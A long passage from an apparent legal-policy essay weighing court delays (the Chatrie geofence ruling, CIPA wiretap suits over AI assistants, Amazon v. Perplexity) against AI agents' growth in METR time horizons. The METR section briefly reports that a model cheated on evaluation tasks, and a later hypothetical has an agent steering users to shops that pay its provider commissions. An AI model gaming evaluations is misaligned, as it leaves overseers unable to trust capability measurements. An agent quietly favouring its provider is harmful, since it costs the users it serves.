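
On May 20, 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He had seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, and police had few other leads. On June 14 they applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on all phones inside a given area at a given time. The warrant went to Google, whose Location History service logged a user's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters.

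Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of them, both inside and outside that radius. Finally, it named three users, including Okello Chatrie. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurring opinion that the officers first asked for fuller data on all 19 and cut the list only because Google insisted.

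The lower-court judges disagreed about whether police had violated the Fourth Amendment. In 2022 a federal trial judge found that the warrant plainly did. Courts normally exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but the judge admitted it under an exception for officers who relied on a warrant in good faith. In 2024 a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, held that police had not conducted a search at all. The full court reheard the case and split seven to seven on that question, so in April 2025 it upheld the outcome in a single sentence. According to a timeline in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *United States v. Chatrie*, Chatrie petitioned the Supreme Court that July. The Court ruled on June 29, 2026, seven years after the robbery.

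Six of the nine justices found that a search had occurred, and Kagan wrote for five of them. Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He relied on property law, reasoning that Location History was in effect Chatrie's diary and still belonged to him when he left it with Google.

The government had argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search, a question *Carpenter* had left open. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that police cannot know in advance what a search will turn up. A time limit would also be hard to apply. If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, could an officer request the morning's data and then, half an hour later, the afternoon's?

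The government also argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had chosen to switch Location History on. The majority replied that Google prompted users repeatedly and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without the service. It also objected to deciding such cases "app-by-app, feature-by-feature", because neither phone users nor police officers could then know what the law was until a court had ruled on the feature. In effect, the majority gave up the narrow method the Court had used in *Carpenter*. Police now conduct a Fourth Amendment search whenever they get historical location data from a phone or app company, however short the period it covers.

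Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought this reckless. Whether a surveillance technique needs a warrant depends on how precise, cheap and intrusive it is, which varies by technology, so Alito thought a case about a procedure Google no longer supported was an odd place to announce general principles. He also asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches, and the majority did not say. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that state courts already disagree about warrants to identify people who searched for a certain phrase: Colorado's highest court treated this as a search in 2023, and Pennsylvania's decided in 2025 that police needed no warrant.

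Above all, the Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It returned that question to the Fourth Circuit, which by October 20 had set a date for argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Police therefore know that they need a warrant for a geofence search, but not whether such a warrant can be lawful. This uncertainty is the main complaint in *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina blog NC Criminal Law. The post also predicts that the good-faith exception will leave Chatrie's conviction standing.

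### What Google had already changed

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. During those years the company did much of the governing of these searches itself. It worked out the three-step procedure with law enforcement, and police forces across the country used it.

After the trial judge's ruling in 2022, Google began refusing warrants that it considered too broad. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court in a brief that it had since objected to over 3,000 warrants, and that police never replied in more than 2,500 of those cases. One warrant covered over a thousand people at funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. The trial judge's ruling bound nobody outside the case, but it gave the largest recipient of these warrants a reason to resist them. Case-by-case adjudication can therefore have effects that a count of binding rules would miss.

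Then Google ended the practice by changing its product. In December 2023, it announced in *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* that it would store each user's history on the user's own device and encrypt backups so that Google could not read them. Google presented this as giving users more control and did not mention the police. Its brief to the Court confirms that by July 2025 it had deleted the histories on its servers or moved them to users' devices, and that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History. No party disputed this. The Court ruled eleven months later, when the only company known to have complied with such warrants could no longer do so.

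The broad holding still matters because many companies besides Google collect the same kind of data. A holding limited to Google's Location History would have been nearly useless on the day it came out. The North Carolina post cites the Starbucks app, which collects precise locations and states no limit on how long it keeps them. EFF warns that police can also buy location data from brokers who gather it from apps, or get warrants for tower dumps. The day after *Chatrie*, the justices vacated geofence rulings by a Texas court and a federal appeals court and told both to reconsider, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

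### Lags and corrections

The table measures each lag up to the Supreme Court's decision, because only then does a single rule bind the whole country. Some legislatures and lower courts acted sooner. In 2024, for instance, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi declared geofence warrants categorically unlawful. Except for *Chatrie*, the starting dates are years by which police were known to be using the technique. Most of these dates come from early court cases, so the true lags may be longer. The table omits *Berger* because that case depended on the wording of a state law.

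| Case | Technique | In use by | Lag | Correction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmstead*, 1928 | Telephone tap | 1890s | About 30 years or more | 39 years |
| *Katz*, 1967 | Microphone outside a phone booth | 1942 | None: a 1942 ruling already covered such devices | Still in force (it replaced the 1942 rule after 25 years) |
| *Smith*, 1979 | Pen register | 1965 | At least 14 years | Still in force for dialed numbers; 39 years until the Court refused to extend its reasoning |
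| *Kyllo*, 2001 | Thermal imager | 1991 | At least 10 years | Still in force, with its public-use test unresolved |
| *Jones*, 2012 | GPS tracker on a car | 1999 | At least 13 years | Still in force |
| *Riley*, 2014 | Phone search during an arrest | 2005 | At least 9 years | Still in force |
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | Cell-tower records | 2005 | At least 13 years | Still in force; 8 years until the Court settled shorter periods |
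| *Chatrie*, 2026 | Geofence warrant | 2016 | 10 years | Too recent to say |

From *Smith* onward, the lags range from about nine to about fourteen years, with no clear trend. The correction times are harder to interpret because the Court has overruled only one of these eight decisions outright. It may mostly get them right, or it may prefer to work around an old rule, as it has with *Smith*, which leaves police officers and phone companies to guess how much of the rule survives.

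The harm from a long lag varies from case to case. Before the Court ruled on thermal imaging, police in much of the country could scan houses freely. Geofence warrants at least went through a magistrate from the start, and Google added its own checks.

### How far the comparison carries

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government. *Chatrie* directly restricts the police, not the companies that hold the data (ZwillGen, *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches*, 2026). None of these eight decisions would help a court choose between Amazon and Perplexity, or help a shopper learn what an agent's provider may do with a password. The history is useful as a record of how American judges handle unfamiliar technology, though even for that purpose the conditions differ in important ways.

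Courts get a steady supply of surveillance cases because defendants have both the motive and the means to challenge any new technique prosecutors rely on. A defendant who gets the key evidence excluded may go free, and the public pays for a lawyer if the defendant cannot afford one. The good-faith exception weakens the motive, since a defendant can win the argument and still stay in prison, but it has not stopped the challenges.

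Disputes over AI agents are mostly private, so they reach court only when a plaintiff is willing to pay for a lawsuit. A shopper whose agent orders the wrong kettle will return it rather than sue. A large company can afford to sue but may have cheaper options. Amazon took Perplexity to court, for example, but then blocked Meta's Muse instead of suing. Companies that do sue can settle before a judge rules. Whole kinds of agent might therefore spread for years without an appellate decision, so the lags in the table, if anything, understate how long courts would take to address them.

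In other respects the table makes case-by-case adjudication look worse than it should. *Amazon v. Perplexity* produced an appellate ruling in nine months because Amazon asked for an injunction, whereas Chatrie waited five years from the warrant for an appellate ruling. Courts' mistakes should also be easier to fix, since Congress can rewrite the CFAA but had no power to overturn *Olmstead*.

The defendant in a lawsuit over an AI agent also usually has more control over the technology than investigators had in the surveillance cases, because it builds the product. The agent who scanned Danny Kyllo's house did not design thermal imagers, and the police who wanted Location History could not stop Google from moving it. Perplexity, by contrast, can rewrite Comet's assistant while Amazon's case is still in the trial court. A judgment about the old version might then settle little more than what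 Perplexity owes for its past conduct.

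## How long rulings take and how fast agents change

Perplexity may have years to rewrite Comet before Amazon's case goes to trial. Federal civil cases that went to trial in the year to June 2026 took a median of 33.7 months to get there, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. At that pace, Amazon's case would go to trial in August 2028. This seems to support the first premise of the argument against adjudication, that agents change faster than courts rule. But courts can make law well before a trial, and new law is not always needed when agents become more capable.

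### Where the time goes

The lag starts when someone first uses a technique, often long before anyone goes to court. Police were using geofence warrants three years before the robbery that led to *Chatrie*. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, and Amazon sued less than four months later. This part of the lag is hard to predict because it depends on whether the technique harms someone with the motive and money to sue.

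The parties then wait for a first order. Judge Chesney granted Amazon's injunction four months after the complaint. The median civil case ended 6.9 months after filing in the year to June 2026, but many cases settle, which makes no law. The median is also a poor guide to how fast judges work. It was 22.5 months a year earlier, apparently because courts were clearing a backlog. They closed about 190,000 more cases that year than the next, and the number of civil cases over three years old fell by more than half.

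An appeal usually adds most of a year, and appeals courts are not speeding up. The national median has stayed between 9.7 and 9.9 months since 2021 (U.S. Courts, *U.S. Court of Appeals* profile). In the year to June 2026, the median ranged from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit to 15.9 in the Second, with the Ninth at 11.5 (U.S. Courts, *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*).

Judges spend little of this time writing opinions, at least in the Ninth Circuit. In the year to September 2025, the median appeal there spent 6.7 months waiting for the parties' briefs and another 5.6 waiting for a hearing or for judges to take it up without one. After a hearing, the judges typically ruled within 1.4 months. Perplexity's whole appeal took less than five months, even though the panel took nearly two months to rule after the hearing. The earlier stages went faster because federal law requires courts to expedite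 disputes over preliminary injunctions.

Most cases take far longer than Amazon's did to produce an appellate ruling. U.S. Courts reports that, for appeals decided on their merits in the same year, the median time from the first filing in the lower court to the final appellate ruling was 33.9 months.

Even then, the law may differ between regions. If another appeals court disagreed with the Ninth Circuit about AI agents, this circuit split would last until the Supreme Court or Congress settled it. The Supreme Court decided only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), whereas the appeals courts decided 24,510 on the merits in the year to March 2026. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court ruled within a year of receiving the petition. The investigation, the trial court and the Fourth Circuit took the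 other six years.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how fast agents are improving is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

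A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third.

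METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, and 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, counting only models released since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth is still exponential on tasks that a computer can check, and gives the doubling time as four months.

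Forecasters have struggled to keep up with AI agents' progress. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR put the next version, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that her forecast already looked much too conservative. METR published both measurements between Amazon's complaint and Judge Chesney's order.

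Models improved at a similar speed on ARC-AGI-3, a very different test. It puts a model into small game-like worlds without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That improvement took eight months, slightly less than the time between Amazon's complaint and the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

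### How much agents improve during a case

If time horizons double at a steady rate, the growth during a case is easy to calculate:

growth factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

At a seven-month doubling time, nine months is about 1.3 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 2.4 (2^1.3). The table shows the same calculation for three periods, using both METR's original doubling time and its estimate for models since 2023.

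| Period | Months | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity*, complaint to appellate ruling | 9 | 2.4 times | 4.3 times |
| Median appeal, first filing to final appellate ruling | 33.9 | 29 times | 240 times |
| *Chatrie*, robbery to Supreme Court ruling | 85 | 4,500 times | 900,000 times |

METR's rate for the whole period since 2019, the year *Chatrie* began, gives growth by a factor of about 9,200 over the length of the case. The figure of 900,000 doesn't describe that period because it uses the faster rate, which applies only since 2023. It is also not a sensible forecast for a case of the same length that starts today. Applied to a model with a 16-hour time horizon, it implies that by 2034 AI will complete tasks that would take one person about 7,000 working years, and the measure stops meaning much long before tasks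 reach that length.

Small errors in the doubling time also matter much more over long periods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error of 10% would be tolerable in the nine-month calculation, where it would put the answer between 3.7 and 5.0, but over 85 months it would put the answer anywhere from about 260,000 to 4 million.

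The time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's tests had too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's November update added much longer tasks to deal with the shortage. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was uncertain because the model cheated on some tasks. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

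Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equal improvements, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the *Chatrie* calculation more than the one for Perplexity, because the leading models had passed 30 minutes before Amazon sued.

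The most serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. METR's own update reported weaker results on tasks that call for judgment, and its staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Shopping for a kettle is probably closer to METR's clearly specified tasks than to designing an evaluation, but handling a disputed refund may not be.

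### When a better agent needs a new rule

Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how often new legal rulings are needed. If Comet's assistant became a hundred times more capable but still worked through the user's browser and followed the user's directions, the August holding would probably still cover it. *Riley* has likewise covered a decade of better phones without another Supreme Court case. The changes at Perplexity that matter most to the law have little to do with time horizons. Moving an agent to the cloud changes whose machine contacts the website, and a company can do that however capable the agent is.

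Capability does matter when it changes a fact that a rule depends on. The Ninth Circuit relied on the user's direction of the agent, and an agent that can work for weeks on one instruction needs less direction. At some point an agent will choose purchases that its user never thought about, but that happens once for this rule, not every four months. The number of doublings is a better guide here than the growth factor. There have been about two doublings during Amazon's case so far, and there would be nearly eight during a median appeal at the current rate. A court that rules after two doublings has a reasonable chance of describing agents that people still use, while one that rules after eight may be describing a product that nobody sells.

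Courts can also act before they settle the law. Judge Chesney issued her injunction roughly one doubling after the complaint, and in an emergency a judge can issue a temporary order within days. Because the injunction covered Perplexity's AI agents in general, Perplexity presumably could not have avoided it by upgrading Comet. But interim orders are a poor substitute for a rule because they bind only the parties and rest on limited evidence. The Ninth Circuit also vacated this injunction.

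The first premise therefore holds for agents' capabilities, even on the cautious figures, but only partly for the questions courts must answer. It is strongest where a rule depends on a product's design, as the August ruling does.

### Kerr's case for waiting

Slow rulings may even be an advantage. The best-developed argument for this is law professor Orin Kerr's *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), which starts with an imaginary Year Zero, when neither criminals nor police have any tools. Police can watch suspects in public, question witnesses, search houses and make arrests, and the Fourth Amendment sets a balance between their power and people's privacy. New tools then upset that balance.

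According to Kerr, when new technology shifts the balance between police and criminals, the Supreme Court tries to restore it, a process he calls equilibrium-adjustment. The Court tends to tighten the rules on police when a tool makes evidence much easier to get, as it did for thermal imagers, and to loosen them when a tool helps criminals, as it did by letting police search cars without a warrant. If each rule corrects for a different invention, that would explain why Fourth Amendment law looks so haphazard, with a warrant required to search a house but not a car.

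A judge who wants to restore a balance needs time to learn how far a technology has upset it. Kerr argues that a lasting rule is possible only once the technology is fairly stable. A judge can instead rule early and accept that the rule is time-bound. Kerr generally prefers waiting because early rulings carry a high risk of error. He advises the Supreme Court to decline most cases about a new technology until the technology's use and social effects have settled.

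The surveillance cases give this advice mixed support. *Riley* supports it. If the justices had ruled in 2005, when police were already searching phones during arrests, they would have thought mostly about call logs and text messages. By 2014 they could see that a phone held most of its owner's private life, and they agreed unanimously. But the Court made its mistake in *Olmstead* in 1928, even though the telephone was half a century old and police had been tapping lines for about 30 years. In *Chatrie* the Court waited so long that Google had already ended the practice in dispute.

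### If agents never settle

Kerr's advice assumes that a technology eventually becomes stable. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every few months, the right moment to rule might never come.

However, a rule needs stability only in the facts it depends on. Phones kept changing after *Riley*, but they still held at least as much private information. Where AI agents run has not been stable. In little over a year, Perplexity released agents that work through the user's browser, in the cloud and on the user's device. Other facts have hardly changed: a person asks for something, a company supplies the agent and a website's owner may object. A court could base a rule on those facts without waiting for capability to level off, although the person's role is shrinking.

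Kerr's reasons for waiting are also weaker outside constitutional law, because Congress can correct a court's early mistake there. Courts would find it harder to decide what balance to restore between two companies than in a Fourth Amendment case, where judges can start from an older limit on police power. Amazon could point to a time when shoppers saw its advertisements, and Perplexity to a time when shoppers could use any browser they liked.

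Only the Supreme Court can fully follow Kerr's advice, because it chooses nearly all of its cases. Judge Chesney could not refuse to hear Amazon's lawsuit just because agents were still changing, and the Ninth Circuit had to decide Perplexity's appeal. For those courts, a narrow ruling is the closest option to waiting, because it settles the dispute and leaves the larger question to later judges who will know more.

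A narrow ruling also resembles Kerr's second option, the time-bound rule. The Ninth Circuit described how advanced the Assistant "currently" is, which leaves room for later judges to reconsider. But the ruling has no expiry date, so it remains binding in the Ninth Circuit until another case gives the court a reason to revisit it. The median appeal there ends 32 months after the first filing.

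## Whether many narrow rulings add up to a general rule

Defenders of the common law, the body of law that judges build up by deciding cases, expect later judges to gradually answer the questions the Ninth Circuit left open about AI agents. The third premise of the argument against adjudication is that judges will not do this, or not in time. Judges have done it before, though the Supreme Court took 14 years to get from *Jones*, which concerned a tracker on one man's Jeep, to *Chatrie*, which set a rule for all the location histories that phone and app companies hold.

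### Why narrow rulings might add up

The common-law argument begins with the difficulty of writing rules for facts nobody can know in advance. Someone drafting a law on shopping agents in 2024 would have had to guess where the software would run, who would object to it and on what grounds, whereas the judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* had evidence about which machine sent which message. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, 2026) that detailed rules need local knowledge that keeps changing, so regulators who act early codify answers "before the questions have even stabilized".

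A judge with a new dispute looks for a similar older case and asks whether the reason for its result still applies. If other judges find the analogy convincing, they use it too, and eventually lawyers can state the pattern as a rule. Goldman takes an early step of this sort by suggesting that a copyright case about remote video recorders might help with cloud-based agents.

Courts should also discard bad rules over time. People have more reason to sue or appeal over a rule that causes trouble than over one that works, so courts get more chances to reconsider the bad ones.

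Dickinson concludes that the law of contracts, torts and crimes can already handle AI, and that changes to it should be rare, modest and general. The article describes a cycle, running from the printing press through elevators to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate it badly. (Not everyone dislikes statutes that name a technology. The law professor Paul Ohm has defended them for surveillance.)

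One difficulty is that the courts now dealing with AI agents are mostly applying statutes. Dickinson uses one of these, the CFAA, as a case study in the dangers of technology-specific lawmaking. A judge deciding what "access" means in that 1986 statute has less freedom than one developing the law of trespass. The argument therefore applies better to the contract claims Amazon turned to in September than to its original hacking claim.

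### Agency law for AI agents

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, wants judges to start from agency law, the body of common law that covers people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. Judges have spent centuries working out when an employer is liable for what a worker does. In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a worker who is moving a customer's furniture, stops to buy packing tape and a lottery ticket, and hits someone's car. Courts have a method for deciding whether the customer must pay because they have seen so many similar cases.

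Ball would treat an AI agent as the user's tool and hold the user responsible for what it does, including crimes it commits on the user's behalf, unless the agent goes wildly beyond its job. The user's prompts, the user agreement and possibly the developer's standing instructions to the model define that job. A user who asks for a flight would be responsible for the ticket the agent buys, but presumably not for a plan to kidnap an airline boss's son and demand tickets as ransom. Disputes could go to a new kind of tribunal, perhaps an arbitration system, with a right of appeal to the civil courts.

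The Ninth Circuit has since called Comet's assistant a tool and not a person, which fits the first half of this proposal. The second half is harder. When an employee causes an accident, the victim can usually sue both the employee and the employer. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so a court would have to choose between the user and the developer, and the old cases offer limited help because they didn't involve a developer.

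The new tribunal could also undercut the rest of the plan. Arbitrators usually decide in private, and their decisions do not bind anyone in later disputes. If most disputes ended in the tribunal, judges would no longer get the cases they need to update agency law. Publishing reasoned decisions would help, and so would the right of appeal if people used it, but Ball left the tribunal's design for later work. Arbitration also normally requires both sides to agree, and a website owner who objects to an agent may have no contract with the company behind the agent.

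### Why they might not

In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a real dispute can mislead a judge who is making a rule, although common lawyers think it helps. The facts in front of the judge are vivid, so the judge tends to take them as typical of everything the rule will cover. Often they are not, since ordinary disputes seldom reach a judge. If the Ninth Circuit had written a rule for all AI agents with Comet in mind, the judges would have been thinking about a company that chose not to identify its agent to a giant online store, but their rule would also have governed agents that book dental appointments.

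The best reply to Schauer is that a narrow ruling limits any distortion to cases with similar facts, and the next case will involve different facts. This reply holds only if another case is brought and ends in a ruling.

Many lawsuits settle before a court rules, and neither side has much reason to pay for a ruling that will mainly help strangers. A company that expects many similar claims does have a reason, but it can settle the cases it would probably lose and fight the ones it would probably win, so the precedents will tend to favor it. Defenders of the common law can answer that people settle according to what they expect a court to do, so one clear precedent governs thousands of disputes that never reach a judge. They can add that where the law is unclear, the two sides are more likely to disagree about their chances and keep litigating. This is plausible when the stakes are moderate,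 but a small business facing a ruinous award may settle even a claim it thinks is weak.

Some harms never lead to a lawsuit. An agent might always choose the shop that pays its provider a commission, costing each user an extra dollar or two. Few users would notice, and none would hire a lawyer over it. The usual remedy is a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. A legislature can also make suing more attractive by setting a minimum award.

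### California's wiretap law

California's wiretap law is a useful test because it does set a minimum award. Under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) of 1967, victims of eavesdropping can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. They can seek the $5,000 even if they lost nothing, so plaintiffs are not scarce. According to a Bloomberg Law story that the blogger Dissent (2025) reposted as *Wiretap Suits Pit Old Privacy Laws Against New AI Technology*, plaintiffs filed at least a dozen complaints about AI on customer calls in one federal trial court, the Northern District of California, between 2023 and July 2025.

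Most of these disputes concern section 631, which makes it illegal to read or try to learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone taking part, to use what is learned this way, or to help someone else do any of this. Courts agree that people cannot eavesdrop on their own conversations, so only a third party can violate it. The Ninth Circuit reaffirmed this in *Thomas v. Papa John's* (Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Affirms That CIPA Only Applies to Third Party Eavesdropping*).

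AI systems make it hard to say who is a third party. A customer named Taylor called Domino's to order a pizza and gave her address and card details to someone she thought was an employee. She alleged that she was actually speaking to an AI assistant supplied by a company called ConverseNow. If the assistant is simply part of Domino's, the call had two parties and nobody overheard it. If ConverseNow counts as a separate party, it listened to a call that Taylor meant for Domino's. Legislators in 1967 were thinking of silent listeners, but this assistant allegedly took part in the conversation.

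An AI vendor resembles both a tape recorder and a person listening on a second handset, which courts treated differently in old telephone cases. A caller who tapes a conversation has not brought in an eavesdropper, because the recorder is only a tool. But in 1985 the California Supreme Court held that someone who listened on a second handset, at one caller's invitation, had violated section 631.

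Weil's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two tests that judges have developed from these comparisons. Under the extension test, the vendor is a third party only if it used the conversation for its own purposes. Otherwise it is an extension of its business customer, "like a tape recorder", as the law firm Jones Walker puts it. Under the capability test, the vendor is a third party if it could have used the conversation for its own purposes, even if it did not.

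### From Javier to Taylor

The capability test comes from a case brought by Florentino Javier, who requested an insurance quote online and alleged that another company's software had recorded his activity on the site. In May 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that Javier's later click on a privacy policy was not valid consent, because the recording had already begun. After the case returned to the trial court, the judge ruled in 2023 that the software company could count as a third party because it was able to use the data for other purposes. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the judge also found that Javier had sued too late, so he lost.

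The reasoning relied on the structure of section 631, which has a separate clause punishing people for using what they overheard. If the clause on reading messages also required use, that separate clause would add almost nothing.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, decided on February 10, 2025, a judge in the Northern District of California applied the test to AI. Google's service gave businesses a virtual agent to answer calls, and it also transcribed calls and suggested replies to human staff. Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, which required it to show that the plaintiffs would lose even if everything in their complaint were true. Google compared its service to a tape recorder and said that it had not trained its AI on the calls. According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), the judge rejected all of Google's arguments. The judge inferred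 that Google was technically able to use the data because its terms of service allowed it to do so if the business agreed.

That inference shows the weakness of the capability test. Most companies that process calls on their own servers could probably reuse those calls, so ordinary suppliers could count as eavesdroppers under the test. The extension test could miss actual eavesdroppers, because callers can rarely find out what a vendor does with a recording.

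Judge Susan Illston of the same court chose the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow* on August 11, 2025 (Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025)). But Taylor's claim would probably have survived the extension test too. She alleged that ConverseNow actually used callers' data to improve its services, and the judge relied on that allegation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025).

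The table lists the main CIPA rulings from *Javier* on, including some that involve ordinary websites but that judges and lawyers cite in the AI cases.

| Case | Court and date | Technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Javier v. Assurance IQ* | Ninth Circuit, May 2022 | Recording of website visits | Consent must come before recording |
| *Javier*, after the appeal | Northern District of California, 2023 | Same | Capability test, but plaintiff sued too late |
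| *Ambriz v. Google* | Northern District of California, February 2025 | AI for call centers | Claim continues, capability test |
| *Gutierrez v. Converse* | Ninth Circuit, July 2025 | Website chat | Company wins |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Northern District of California, August 2025 | AI that takes phone orders | Claims continue, capability test |
| *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* | Northern District of California, October 2025 | Meta's tracking code | Company wins |
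| *Karwowski v. Gen Digital* | Ninth Circuit, October 2025 | Browser extension | Company wins |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Southern District of California, November 2025 | AI that analyzes calls | Claim continues |
| *Thele v. Google* | Northern District of California, July 2026 | Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed, then plaintiffs amended |
| *In re Otter.AI* | Northern District of California, August 2026 | AI notetaker for meetings | Main wiretap claims continue |

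### Why appeals have settled so little

*Gutierrez* appears to reject the capability test. A customer of the shoe company Converse had used the chat window on its website, which ran on another company's software. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse because the evidence showed at most that the software company could have read the messages, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown (2025)). Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case* interprets the ruling to mean that capability alone is not enough.

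The conflict is smaller than it looks because the capability test decides only who counts as a third party. A plaintiff must still show that the third party read the message or tried to. An AI assistant that answers a caller has to process the caller's words as they arrive, so *Gutierrez* may not help a company like ConverseNow much.

In *Karwowski* the plaintiffs lost because they had not adequately alleged that the maker of a browser extension was a third party to their exchanges with search engines (Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025)). The ruling could matter a great deal to companies whose agents work through a browser. But the Ninth Circuit decided *Karwowski*, like *Javier* and *Gutierrez*, in a memorandum, a short opinion that does not bind later courts. And because CIPA is a state law, even a binding Ninth Circuit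 opinion would not control California's own courts, and only the California Supreme Court can settle the statute's meaning for all courts.

The Ninth Circuit also sees a lopsided selection of cases. A plaintiff can appeal a dismissal immediately, which is how all three of these cases got there. A company that loses a motion to dismiss normally has to wait until the case ends to appeal, and it may well settle first. Orders like those in *Ambriz* and *Taylor* therefore seldom reach an appeals court, although they contain most of the reasoning about AI.

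Lawsuits over ordinary websites show that many cases can still leave a basic legal question unsettled. California passed a pen register provision in 2015 for the police, and plaintiffs' lawyers later used it against businesses whose websites share visitors' internet addresses with advertisers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026), an analysis of a reform bill for legislators, cites the bill's sponsor as saying that lawsuits under the California Invasion of Privacy Act rose from about 600 to 4,000 in 18 months. Federal judges mostly let the pen register claims proceed, and state judges mostly dismissed them. Some state judges had started to follow the federal rulings, as the common-law argument predicts, but no California appeals court had published a decision on whether the provision covers software. The committee found that businesses generally settled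 quickly because the potential awards were so large. Those awards made it worthwhile to sue, but they also made it risky for a business to defend a case long enough to get a precedent.

### Judges ask for a new statute

Some judges are frustrated with the statute. In *Gutierrez*, Judge Jay Bybee wrote separately that California had failed to update section 631 since 1967 and added, "It is not our job to do it for them." Three months later, in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called CIPA's language "a total mess."

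A woman with anorexia visited a treatment center's website, where code told Meta which pages she viewed. The data went to Meta about 0.2 seconds after it went to the center. Judge Chhabria ruled that the center was not liable because her message to the center was no longer in transit by the time Meta could read it. He admitted that this result was strange, since Meta would have been doing much the same thing if the data had arrived a second earlier, and said courts had been "all over the map" on the question. He urged the Legislature to rewrite the law and asked other judges to read it narrowly until then.

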